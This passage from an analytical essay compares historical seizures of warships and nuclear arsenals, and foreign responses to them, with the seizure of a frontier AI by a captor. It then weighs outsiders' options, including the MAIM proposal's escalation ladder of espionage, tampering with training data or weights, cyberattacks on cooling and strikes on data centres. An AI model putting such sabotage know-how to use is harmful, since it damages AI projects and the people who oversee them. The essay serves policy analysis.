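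Pétain's Vichy government broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. General René Mascaro, in *Le drame de Mers el-Kébir*, calls the attack a massacre, and The National Archives' *Mers-el-Kébir* notes that many people in France regard it as the ultimate betrayal by a close ally. Somerville privately thought it a terrible political mistake. Churchill claimed that it helped Britain by convincing foreign governments, above all the American one, that Britain would go on fighting.

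Elsewhere Britain got the same result with far less killing. On the same day, its forces boarded French ships in British ports, and the only serious fighting Hull describes there killed a British sailor and a Frenchman. At Alexandria in Egypt, Admiral Andrew Cunningham negotiated with a French squadron for several days. The French agreed to unload their fuel and remove essential parts of their guns, and the ships stayed in port until they joined the Allies in 1943. Cunningham had an easier task than Somerville, because Alexandria was a British base and the French could not leave without his permission. He was also willing to let his deadlines slip.

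### The scuttling at Toulon

After Allied troops landed in French North Africa in November 1942, Germany occupied the rest of France and finally tried to take the French fleet. Its forces broke into the naval base at Toulon before dawn on 27 November. Admiral Jean de Laborde, who commanded the main fleet there, disliked the British intensely and had refused to take his ships over to the Allies, but he ordered his crews to sink the ships. They destroyed more than 70 vessels, including the *Strasbourg* and two battleships that the British had damaged at Mers-el-Kébir. The Germans captured mainly small or damaged ships.

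Critics of the 1940 attack take the scuttling as proof that it was unnecessary. Darlan's standing order was still in force after more than two years of defeat and humiliation, and an admiral who hated Britain carried it out. The attack had permanently removed only one old battleship, and the French eventually destroyed the others themselves. French sailors scuttled their ships even though the attack had given them their best reason to side with Germany.

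Defenders of the attack answer that Churchill had to decide in July 1940, when Britain expected an invasion and a few captured battleships might have made a great difference. He could not know how Laborde would behave in 1942. They can also point out that Germany broke its promise, as the British had predicted, and that the scuttling nearly came too late, since German troops were already inside the base when the crews began.

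Less than two weeks later, Admiral Louis Derrien surrendered the French base at Bizerte in Tunisia to the Germans, with several submarines and small warships intact. He had received contradictory orders, and the Germans had threatened to kill his men if he resisted. Outsiders could not safely assume that every French commander would sink his ships, as Laborde had.

The scuttling at Toulon shows that Darlan's promise was sincere and that most of his navy would honour it, but not that Britain could have known this in July 1940. Alexandria is probably stronger evidence against the attack, because patient officers disarmed a French squadron there that same month, without knowing whether Darlan would keep his promise. It is uncertain whether Somerville could have done the same in an open French port with reinforcements coming.

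### Syria, 2024

Israel had tolerated the arsenal of Syria's ruling Assad family for decades before rebels drove Bashar al-Assad from power on 8 December 2024. It often bombed Iranian forces in Syria and arms on their way to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, but it left most of the Syrian army's own missiles, aircraft and ships alone. Assad was an enemy, but he was predictable and had kept his border with Israel mostly quiet.

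The rebels who replaced Assad worried Israel more. Their leading group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), had once been the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had broken with al-Qaeda years earlier and now spoke of moderation, but he had governed only one province, and it was unclear whether he controlled the other armed groups. Assad's soldiers had deserted and left bases and weapons unguarded, so an extremist faction or an arms dealer might have reached them first.

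Israel's air force had been watching Syria for years, so Israel knew a great deal about the weapons, but it knew very little about who would control them next. It made the new authorities no offer comparable to the British ones. Its strikes began almost as soon as Assad had gone, before there was a settled government to receive an ultimatum. On 10 December, when most of the bombing was done, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned Syria's new rulers that Israel would respond forcefully if they let Iran return or let Iranian weapons reach Hezbollah, according to Israel Hayom's *Operation Arrow of Bashan* (2024).

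Sources disagree about the number of strikes, partly because they count different things:

- The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), reported more than 350 strikes from the air, along with attacks by missile ships on two ports where 15 Syrian naval vessels were docked.
- Press accounts of the same 48 hours give larger totals for the whole operation. Defense Mirror's *Israel Cripples Syrian Naval Fleet, Air Force in 2 Days of Bombing* has more than 400 attacks, and NewsX's *Israel unleashes 480 airstrikes on Syria in just 48 hours* has about 480.
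- A conflict monitor treats several strikes on one place in one day as a single event. ACLED's *Syria Israeli airstrikes reach an all time high after Assad regime falls* (2024) therefore records just over 300 events for the year up to 15 December, more than a third of them after Assad fell.

The targets included airfields, air defences, Scud missiles, a squadron of MiG fighters and, according to the American think tank FDD (2024), chemical weapons facilities. ACLED says the campaign destroyed 70 to 80 per cent of the old regime's strategic military capabilities within two days. The figure comes from an Israeli press report of the army's claims, so it may be too high.

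Israel suffered few losses in the operation because hardly anyone shot back. Syria's new government was left with almost no air force, navy or air defences, so it could do little to keep out any of its neighbours. Israeli troops also moved into the buffer zone that a 1974 agreement had created between the two countries. Netanyahu said he wanted to keep "hostile forces" from seizing it (Global Times, *Israel claims to have destroyed "most" of Syria's advanced weapons stockpiles*).

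The United Nations said that the troops' presence violated the agreement. Ben Saul, a law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, condemned the bombing, saying that international law gives countries no right to disarm another country preventively because they dislike it. Israel maintained that it was removing immediate threats to its citizens. The head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons warned that strikes on chemical weapons sites could spread contamination and destroy evidence of past crimes.

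In its first year, the new government mostly did not behave as Israel had feared. Al-Sharaa, who became interim president in January 2025, repeatedly said that Syria would not serve as a base for attacks on Israel. His forces intercepted weapons bound for Hezbollah, and his officials held direct talks with Israeli officials. He also invited international inspectors to help find and destroy the remaining chemical weapons. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Syria.

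Inside Syria, however, government forces and allied fighters took part in massacres on the coast in March 2025 in which about 1,400 people died, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority. In July government forces were involved in more killings, of members of the Druze minority in the south, and Israel responded by bombing the defence ministry in Damascus. The massacres on the coast did not require Scud missiles, but a government that could not restrain its own fighters might also have struggled to guard a missile depot, which was half of what Israel had been worried about.

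Al-Sharaa's restraint towards Israel is equally weak evidence that the bombing was unnecessary or that it worked. Without an air force, he had good reason to avoid provoking a neighbour that had one. But he had also signalled within days of taking power that he wanted no war with Israel, and the need to rebuild a ruined country gave him a reason for restraint even if he had kept an air force.

### What the attackers had

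Each attack came at a different stage of a possible transfer of control. Britain struck Denmark before anyone had tried to take the fleet, and struck France when Germany had gained some legal power over the ships but did not possess them. Israel struck Syria after the old ruler had gone but before the new one could secure the remaining weapons. Someone who had just seized an AI would be in a similar position to al-Sharaa on his first day, when he held the capital but did not yet control all the weapons.

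The attackers knew where the weapons were. The Danish and French ships were in harbour, and Israel had mapped Syria's bases over many years. The attackers could also check their results fairly easily. The British could see that the *Strasbourg* had left Mers-el-Kébir, and later that evening Gensoul signalled that the warships still there were out of action. An outsider could photograph a ruined data centre, but the photograph would not show whether an engineer had left the night before with the model weights on drives.

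When the Royal Navy took the Danish fleet to England in 1807, it kept the ships from Napoleon, and the Danes could not quickly build more. Taking a copy of an AI's weights would not stop a captor from using the original. Copying also undermines the gentler options. In 1940 the French admiral Gensoul could have sent his squadron to the West Indies, where Germany could not have used it, but an AI project that sent its weights to a neutral country would have to prove that it had kept no copy. French crews at Toulon scuttled their fleet in 1942 as German soldiers broke in. Loyal staff could erase an AI system in the same way, but this would work only if nobody had copied it first. Chips are more like ships because they are bulky, slow to replace and mostly in known buildings. Destroying enough of them would set a captor back even if he still had the weights, at least until he found other chips.

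The states attacked were also weak or unprepared. The Danish army was guarding a different border, the French had just lost a war and were hoping for peace, and Assad's forces had dissolved. None could do much to retaliate. The two countries that led in AI in 2026, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. During a coup, such a country might briefly look like Syria in December 2024, with its officers unsure whose orders to follow, but its submarines would still be at sea, and an attacker would risk nuclear retaliation.

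## When have states held back from an arsenal in danger of capture?

Foreign governments feared that rebels or insiders might gain control of nuclear weapons in the Soviet Union in 1991, Pakistan after 2001 and Russia in 2023, but none attacked. These cases are closer to the seizure of an AI than the British attacks on the Danish and French fleets, because the danger came from inside the country each time. Attacking was also riskier than it had been for Britain, because even a country in turmoil might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

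### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials put their president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest at Foros in Crimea, where he was on holiday. They included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The next morning they announced that an Emergency Committee was running the country because Gorbachev was ill.

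Three officers at Foros were looking after Gorbachev's "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the evidence that Russian prosecutors later collected from them and their superiors. At 4.32 p.m. their equipment signalled that all the lines were dead. Valentin Varennikov, a general among the plotters, told the senior officer that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew about it. In Moscow the duty staff told their commander that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The following evening the officers flew to Moscow with the briefcase, after erasing its memory. According to The Moscow Times, Gorbachev did not have a working connection again until he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August.

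So the lawful controller could not order a launch, but it is much less clear whether the plotters could. There were two more briefcases, one held by the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who was one of the plotters, and the other by the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Tsypkin counts Moiseev as a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times (1991) did too, but printed a correction the next day, after Gorbachev said Moiseev was not involved.

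The officer in charge of the president's briefcase told prosecutors that the whole command system stopped working without it. Tsypkin adds that operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases, and that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any orders from the plotters. These commanders doubted the coup would succeed.

Nikolai Sokov reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, edited by Sokolski and Tertrais (2013). The system's designers had to allow for an American attack that killed the president, so his powers passed to the two military terminals if his own stayed silent for long enough. By Sokov's account, Yazov and Moiseev could raise the alert level of the nuclear forces, and could order a launch if the early-warning system detected incoming missiles. Sokov does not know whether they could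 have launched without such a warning.

He also believes the plotters raised the alert for several hours on 19 August, perhaps to warn Western governments not to interfere. A submarine commander said later that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert. An air force navigator based near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, remembered ground staff loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft, something he had never seen before. Meanwhile, the commander of the rocket forces visibly lowered the readiness of his mobile missiles. Some say he did this to reassure Washington, while others say he wanted the crews back at base where somebody could watch them.

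Western governments mainly worried that the plotters might launch missiles, or that ethnic conflict might let somebody seize warheads in an outlying republic, according to Kramer's *Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (1991). Public statements at the time were meant to calm people and gave little detail. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991) reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, had said the military command structure "was not changed or modified in any way". This was untrue of at least the president's role. Several American experts and a leading Soviet scientist told the same newspaper that the command system had been at risk. A month later, Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, said that Soviet safeguards were "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power, according to another Los Angeles Times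 report (1991).

President George H. W. Bush did not put American forces on a higher alert. He refused to accept the Emergency Committee as a lawful government, called for Gorbachev's return, and telephoned Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance in Moscow. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1994, citing unnamed sources, that Washington also gave Yeltsin intercepted messages between the plotters and military commanders. If that is true, the United States took sides in the struggle for control without using force.

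There is no public evidence that Bush considered an attack, and it is hard to see what one could have achieved. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads, many on submarines or mobile launchers. If Sokov is right, an attack would also have given the plotters a power they may otherwise have lacked, because American missiles on their way to Soviet territory would have triggered the one warning that allowed Yazov and Moiseev to order a launch. Waiting turned out to do little harm, since the coup collapsed on its third day, after troops failed to move against Yeltsin's supporters.

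### Helping the owner to keep control

The coup alarmed Gorbachev as well. In September he ordered a review of the command system and new safeguards against another takeover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Asks New Safeguards on A-Arms Use* (1991). But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and these safeguards would not settle who owned the warheads in republics about to become independent.

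This danger had already alarmed the Soviet army in January 1990, when nationalists reportedly tried more than once to seize nuclear weapons during violence in Azerbaijan. According to Sokov, bombers were waiting to fly warheads out of an airfield near Baku when civilians blocked the runway and armed men set out towards the base. A crew fired an aircraft cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire towards the crowd until it scattered, and the bombers took off. Sokov heard this from an anonymous participant, and a second source confirmed the outline. Over the next year or so, the army withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range ones meant for battlefields and naval warfare) from every republic except Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

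On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from around the world and remove others from its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Sokov thinks the main purpose was to help Soviet leaders bring their weapons back to Russia. The initiative gave Gorbachev a way to collect warheads from the other republics without telling them that he didn't trust them. He accepted on 5 October, but rejected a further proposal to ban land-based missiles with several warheads, which would have removed all the nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and many of those in Ukraine. The Soviet Union relied heavily on these missiles, and its foreign ministry doubted that the two republics would give them up.

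On 2 September Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow to discuss control of the weapons during the coup. He was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published the record of their conversation. Nunn and another senator, Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let Bush spend up to $400 million of the defence budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy their weapons. Bush signed the law in December. Over the next two decades the Nunn–Lugar programme paid for secure railway wagons, better-guarded stores, and the destruction of missiles, bombers and silos. It reduced the number of warheads that anyone could steal, for a fraction of the American defence budget. But it needed the consent of the countries that held the weapons, and Russia eventually withdrew its consent.

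Ukraine was the hardest case. In February 1992 its president halted the return of tactical weapons to Russia. Officers of bomber units in Ukraine and the staff of two nuclear weapon stores swore allegiance to the new state. Ukraine now had bombers and the warheads for them but lacked the codes to arm them. A general who holds a data centre without the passwords would be in a similar position. Russian specialists thought Ukraine could gain operational control in about nine months. Ukrainian military experts had also judged this possible, but advised against it because the country could not afford to maintain a nuclear arsenal.

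The United States insisted that only Russia should inherit nuclear status. It offered money and diplomatic recognition, and did not need to threaten an attack. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996 in return for nuclear fuel, financial help and promises to respect its borders. Ukraine had possessed the warheads without yet being able to control them, which gave everyone time to bargain. Ukrainians have had reason to regret the deal since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

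The move to Russia also created dangers. Sokov says record-keeping was often poor during the rushed withdrawals, and some stores held more warheads than their safety limits allowed. In 1992 the Russian authorities discovered by accident that an employee had been stealing weapons-grade nuclear material, apparently without a buyer in mind.

### Pakistan since 2001

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and General Pervez Musharraf seized power there the next year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials particularly feared that officers who sympathised with jihadists might stage a coup and take the arsenal, or that an insider might steal a weapon or the material for one.

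They had some grounds for this. In 1995 Pakistan's army had arrested about 40 officers suspected of links to Islamic militants. A. Q. Khan, the most famous scientist in the nuclear programme, sold its technology abroad until his network was exposed in 2004. In January 2011 a police bodyguard assigned to Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab, murdered him.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, gives a much more reassuring account in Sokolski and Tertrais. He finds no moment in the nuclear programme's history when Pakistan was in danger of losing control of it, even though control changed hands in 1977, 1988, 1993, 1999 and 2008 through coups, resignations and a plane crash that killed the president. By his count, the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, has about 20,000 troops guarding it. He used to work for the division, so he knows its methods but is also defending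 his former colleagues. He accepts that oversight in the 1990s was weak enough for A. Q. Khan to run a business of his own.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 on Pakistan's nuclear security, including training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. American officials also considered sharing the coded locks that the United States uses on its own warheads, but decided against it, partly for legal reasons and partly because the Pakistanis suspected that the locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. Pakistan would not let Americans visit its nuclear sites, so the United States could not be sure what its money had achieved.

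Journalists have also described plans for a raid. Hersh wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2009 that American and Pakistani officers had been discussing how specially trained American units might help protect the arsenal in a crisis. His sources said that an American team had recently set off after a report that a nuclear component was missing, and had reached Dubai before the report proved false. In 2011 Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* and *National Journal* that American special forces had trained to enter Pakistan after a coup or a theft and disable or remove nuclear weapons.

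Pakistan has consistently denied that its weapons are in danger or that it would let foreigners near them. Its foreign ministry rejected both reports as baseless. In 2009 the American ambassador in Islamabad said the United States had no intention of seizing Pakistani weapons. This does not quite contradict the journalists, since armed forces plan for many things their governments do not intend to do. A plan of some sort probably exists, because several news organisations heard about one from different officials over a decade. The details are much less certain, because most of the officials were anonymous and some may have wanted Pakistan to read about the plan.

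Goldberg and Ambinder also described a side effect that left the weapons less secure. In May 2011 American commandos flew deep into Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden without telling the Pakistani government. Pakistan's army chief reportedly feared that they would come for the warheads next, and the Strategic Plans Division began to move weapons and components more often. To hide them from American satellites and spies, it reportedly used ordinary-looking vans in normal traffic with hardly any guards. A militant who knew the route would have found a van much easier to attack than a base.

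Part of this is well supported. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in their chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, point out that weapons dispersed outside their bases are harder for an enemy to destroy but easier to steal. Pakistan had also long feared raids. In late 1979, after reports that the United States was considering a strike on its nuclear plants, the government ordered the army to defend them.

The evidence for the vans is weaker, since it comes mainly from unnamed sources in Goldberg and Ambinder's article. Pauly and Sagan cite that article as an example of the extreme Western view of Pakistan's arsenal, and they put a Pakistani interior minister's claim that the weapons were "200 percent safe" at the other extreme. It is also hard to know how much of the movement was due to fear of the Americans, because Pakistan has always had to hide its weapons from India. It dispersed them during a military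 standoff with India in 2001 and 2002, when it was still on good terms with the United States, its ally.

Even so, the reported side effect should concern anyone planning to rescue a rival's AI from a seizure. A government that feared such a raid might disperse copies of its model in the same way, and much more easily than Pakistan could move warheads.

### The Wagner mutiny, June 2023

Wagner was a private Russian army that had been fighting in Ukraine. On 23 June 2023 its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned it against the heads of Russia's regular forces. By the next morning his men held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, where Russia was directing much of the war, and an armoured column was driving towards Moscow. Wagner fighters shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. That evening, with the column roughly 200 kilometres from the capital, Prigozhin called off the advance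 after the president of Belarus brokered a deal.

During Prigozhin's mutiny, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev warned of what would happen if Russia's nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world, fell into the hands of "bandits". American intelligence agencies had known for some days that Prigozhin was planning something, but not how far he would go or how many soldiers would join him. They could watch Russia's nuclear forces for unusual activity, and Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said on 25 June that the United States had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture.

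The United States and its allies told Moscow they had no part in the mutiny. President Joe Biden said they wanted to give Vladimir Putin "no excuse" to blame it on the West. According to Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, the American ambassador also said her government hoped Russia's nuclear weapons would stay secure. Western officials reportedly advised Ukraine not to use the confusion to launch attacks inside Russia. No public account suggests that anyone considered military action to protect the weapons.

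These messages went to the lawful controller, and Putin may have worried Western governments more than Prigozhin did. Prigozhin had no known means of using a nuclear weapon, but Putin might have used one if he had mistaken the mutiny for the start of a foreign attack. An outsider that suspected a rival's AI had been seized would face a similar problem. The threatened government would be looking for someone to blame, and foreign forces moving closer to help might confirm its suspicions.

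In July 2023 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, told Reuters that some Wagner fighters had turned off the road to Moscow and reached Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage base. He said they wanted Soviet-era nuclear devices small enough to carry in a backpack, but found the doors to the store closed. Reuters used videos and interviews with residents to trace a Wagner convoy to a town about 100 kilometres from the base, but could not trace it further. A source close to the Kremlin partly supported Budanov's account, saying that fighters had entered an area where Russia kept nuclear weapons.

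The White House said that it had no indication that nuclear weapons or materials had been at risk at any point. Independent specialists doubted that a convoy could have broken into such a well-defended store, and it is unclear whether any of the backpack devices still exist. Ukraine was at war with Russia and benefited from making it look incapable of guarding its weapons. It seems well established that a convoy drove in the general direction of the base, but not that it arrived there or was looking for warheads.

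### Why outsiders did not attack

Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation, and comparing the cases supports it. American forces reportedly prepared a raid on Pakistan, which had roughly 100 warheads in 2011 and no missile that could reach the United States. No such plan has come to light for the Soviet Union or Russia, either of which could have destroyed American cities within an hour. But a plan may have existed and never leaked, and the United States never carried out the one for Pakistan.

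Divided controls also gave outsiders a reason to wait, because someone who seized one part of the command system might lack the others. But it is doubtful how far outsiders could rely on this. Experts still disagree about what Yazov and Moiseev could have done in August 1991, and the US government certainly did not know at the time.

The decision can also depend on one officer. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers while a nuclear device was waiting for a test in the Algerian desert. One of them telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was running the test, and asked him to save the bomb for them. Thiry hesitated for about a day, according to Bruno Tertrais's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, then followed orders from Paris and exploded it, in bad weather and with a disappointing yield. The test left the rebels no device to capture, though Tertrais thinks they could hardly have used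 it as a weapon and that President Charles de Gaulle had brought the test forward mainly to show who was in charge.

The Soviet coup lasted three days and the Wagner mutiny little more than one, which may have left foreign governments too little time to agree on anything drastic. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel, with its targets already mapped, began bombing Syria's arsenal within hours of Assad's fall. An outsider with a prepared plan could also act quickly against someone who had seized an AI, and would want to do so before that person copied the weights.

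Poor information alone does not make governments cautious. Britain attacked Denmark in 1807 based on reports it could not check. Uncertainty may restrain an outsider when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation, but it may encourage an attack when the target is weak and the outsider fears the worst possible captor enough.

In all three nuclear cases, outsiders also had somebody to rely on. Yeltsin was resisting the Soviet coup, the Pakistani army was guarding its own warheads, and Putin still commanded most of Russia's forces. In Syria there was no lawful controller left for outsiders to help. If a head of state seized his country's AI, foreign governments might likewise have only the captor to talk to.

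These cases cannot show which of these explanations matters most. The states in all three had nuclear weapons, while the states that Britain and Israel attacked had none, so the effect of fearing retaliation cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between the two groups. No captor gained lasting control of usable warheads in any of the three cases, so nobody knows whether outsiders would have kept waiting if one had.

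Syria's civil war is a partial test of whether fear of nuclear retaliation explains such restraint, because Syria had no nuclear weapons and outsiders feared that rebels or Hezbollah would capture its chemical ones. In 2012 the Pentagon reportedly estimated that securing the chemical weapons could take 75,000 troops. The United States did not send them, and in 2013, after threatening air strikes over a chemical attack, it agreed with Russia on a plan to remove the weapons. A government may therefore hold back even from a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, because securing the arsenal would take too many troops.

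## What could outsiders do to stop a captured AI, and would it work?

Outsiders would have their best chance of stopping a captured AI in the first hours or days, before the captor had copied the model weights. After that, they could probably still limit his use of the AI by denying him computing power, but they could not be sure of taking it away from him.

The table lists outsiders' options from mildest to most severe. The entries are inferences, since nobody has yet had to respond to the seizure of a frontier AI.

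| Response | Who could use it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Any government, the AI's developer, or a rival company that notices something wrong | People inside the country believing it |
| Help for the lawful controller | Friendly or rival governments, security firms, other AI companies | The lawful controller still being able to act |
| Ending cloud services | The cloud company, or the government whose laws bind it | The captor using machines that the company still runs |
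| Withholding chips, repairs or software updates | Suppliers and their governments | The captor needing supplies soon |
| Sanctions | Governments, mainly of large economies | Plenty of time |
| Cyber sabotage | States with skilled hackers | A way into the system, usually found in advance |
| Physical attack on data centres or power | Armed forces within range | Knowing where the important chips and copies are |

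### Warnings, help and supplies

A public warning is easy to issue and might reach people the captor needs. Guards and engineers may be obeying a general because they think the government sent him, or that his coup has already succeeded. A credible statement that neither is true could change their minds. But the captor would also learn that foreigners have noticed him, which gives him a reason to copy the weights at once, and he could present the warning as proof of a foreign plot. Warning the lawful controller privately first would usually be better.

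Outsiders could then offer practical help, as Washington reportedly did for Yeltsin in 1991. They might tell the AI company which stolen passwords an intruder is using, lend it engineers, or check whether a backup copy of the model has been tampered with. A rival AI company would be best at much of this, but few companies would want a competitor looking through their systems.

If the captor is an executive or an engineer, the company's home government has better options than any foreigner. It can send police to the building, order the local utility to cut the power, and tell the cloud provider to lock the account. A foreign government that discovers the seizure first might achieve most by telling the home government. Telling the home government won't work if the captor is the head of state, because the police answer to him.

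Cloud companies can cut off a captor without waiting for a government, but they may act too late. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings off those servers within days of the newspaper's first article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. A captor could do the same if his cloud provider spent weeks investigating. Suppliers also can't withdraw systems they no longer run. According to the evidence in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company cannot switch off a copy of Claude that the military has installed.

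According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. This would immediately affect a thief with no chips of his own, but not a captor with a full data centre, whose chips would keep working for some time. Sanctions are slower still, and the captor probably expects them. They may have more effect on the bankers, officials and foreign companies deciding whether to work for him.

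Most of these measures would work much better if somebody had planned them in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a cyberattack by a rogue AI. The participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, and wanted all three in place before a crisis.

### The case for MAIM

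Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known proposal for sabotaging a rival's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues developed it for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect other states to disable any superintelligence project before it succeeds, so a government that anticipates this should be reluctant to try for a monopoly.

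The threat is believable, in their view, because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most laboratories and to data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Saboteurs would climb an escalation ladder, starting with the least violent step:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, weights or chip factories so that the AI turns out worse than its developer expected.
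3. Open cyberattacks on power plants or on the systems that cool the chips.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because a state that escalates gradually shows its rival which activities it finds alarming and gives the rival time to stop. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

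Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM disables a dangerous project before anyone can use it. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call disabling a project this way preemption, though most such attacks would be preventive.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has estimated how likely this is to happen, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability that assumes the ones before it are true:

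- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25, so Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that sabotage and threats of sabotage slow AI development by at least six months.

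By his own definitions, though, the chance of a six-month delay should be higher, at 42 per cent (0.70 × 0.60), because the Chinese attacks he describes already cause one. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that sabotage both delays the Americans and makes them give way. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that they affect one another, since China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

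### The critics and the reply

A threat of sabotage works best if the rival knows what would trigger it, but critics doubt that anyone could define the trigger. Delaney points out that a country could add computing power in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so he sees no obvious moment to strike.

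Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is at least one usable red line, which a country would cross when it had a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

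A seizure is easier to define than a level of capability. Any government can understand a rule against taking a particular data centre by force. Violations are much harder to detect, especially when someone uses a password rather than soldiers to take control.

Poor intelligence is a problem for MAIM even without a seizure. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that a government might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments would be frightened even without MAIM, but MAIM calls for them to act on that fear. Mazarr worries that they would end up watching each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Inspections would also help less in a seizure,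 because the captor could throw out the inspectors the lawful government had let in.

A rival could protect itself by putting data centres underground or dividing training runs among many sites. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this much protection would be slow and expensive and make a project less competitive. If a rival hardened its sites anyway and refused all talks, other states would at least know what it intended.

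This dispute matters for seizures because supporters of MAIM have a reason to want AI projects to stay somewhat exposed. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for dominance. Rivals could then see into a project and disable it by hacking instead of bombing. But the same weak security would also help a thief, a disloyal engineer or the government's own generals take the AI.

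Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. A state that stops its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, just as it would if it carried on and the saboteurs succeeded, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja think threats would still be useful because they would steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. That seems a fair reply in the case of a government with a long-term research programme, but it is weaker in the case of a captor, who wants to use the AI he already has.

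### Threatening a captor

MAIM's threats lose much of their force against someone who has seized an AI. A government that abandons a bid for superintelligence stays in office and keeps its existing AI, but a general who gives up a captured AI may face a firing squad, so stopping could be worse for him than anything the saboteurs do. An offer of exile or amnesty might give him a way out if he trusted it, but he might not, since Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after accepting a deal to end the Wagner mutiny.

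The lawful controller may want to meet a foreign power's deadline for shutting down the AI but be unable to. A government with neither the passwords nor any troops near the building might still be able to cut off the electricity. Otherwise, it can only explain the problem and hope that the foreign power believes it. Attacking the government for missing the deadline would hit the people most likely to help.

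This mainly affects Delaney's premise that the target backs down. If that premise's probability fell from 60 to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, his 25 per cent estimate would fall to about 8 per cent. The other probabilities could move in either direction, since outsiders might fear a captor more than they would fear the lawful government but would have less time to prepare an attack.

Sabotage can work even on a captor who ignores threats. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on the victim knowing who attacked. Wrecking a cooling system stops the chips however desperate the person controlling them is. Outsiders facing a captor would therefore have to rely much more on sabotage than on threats.

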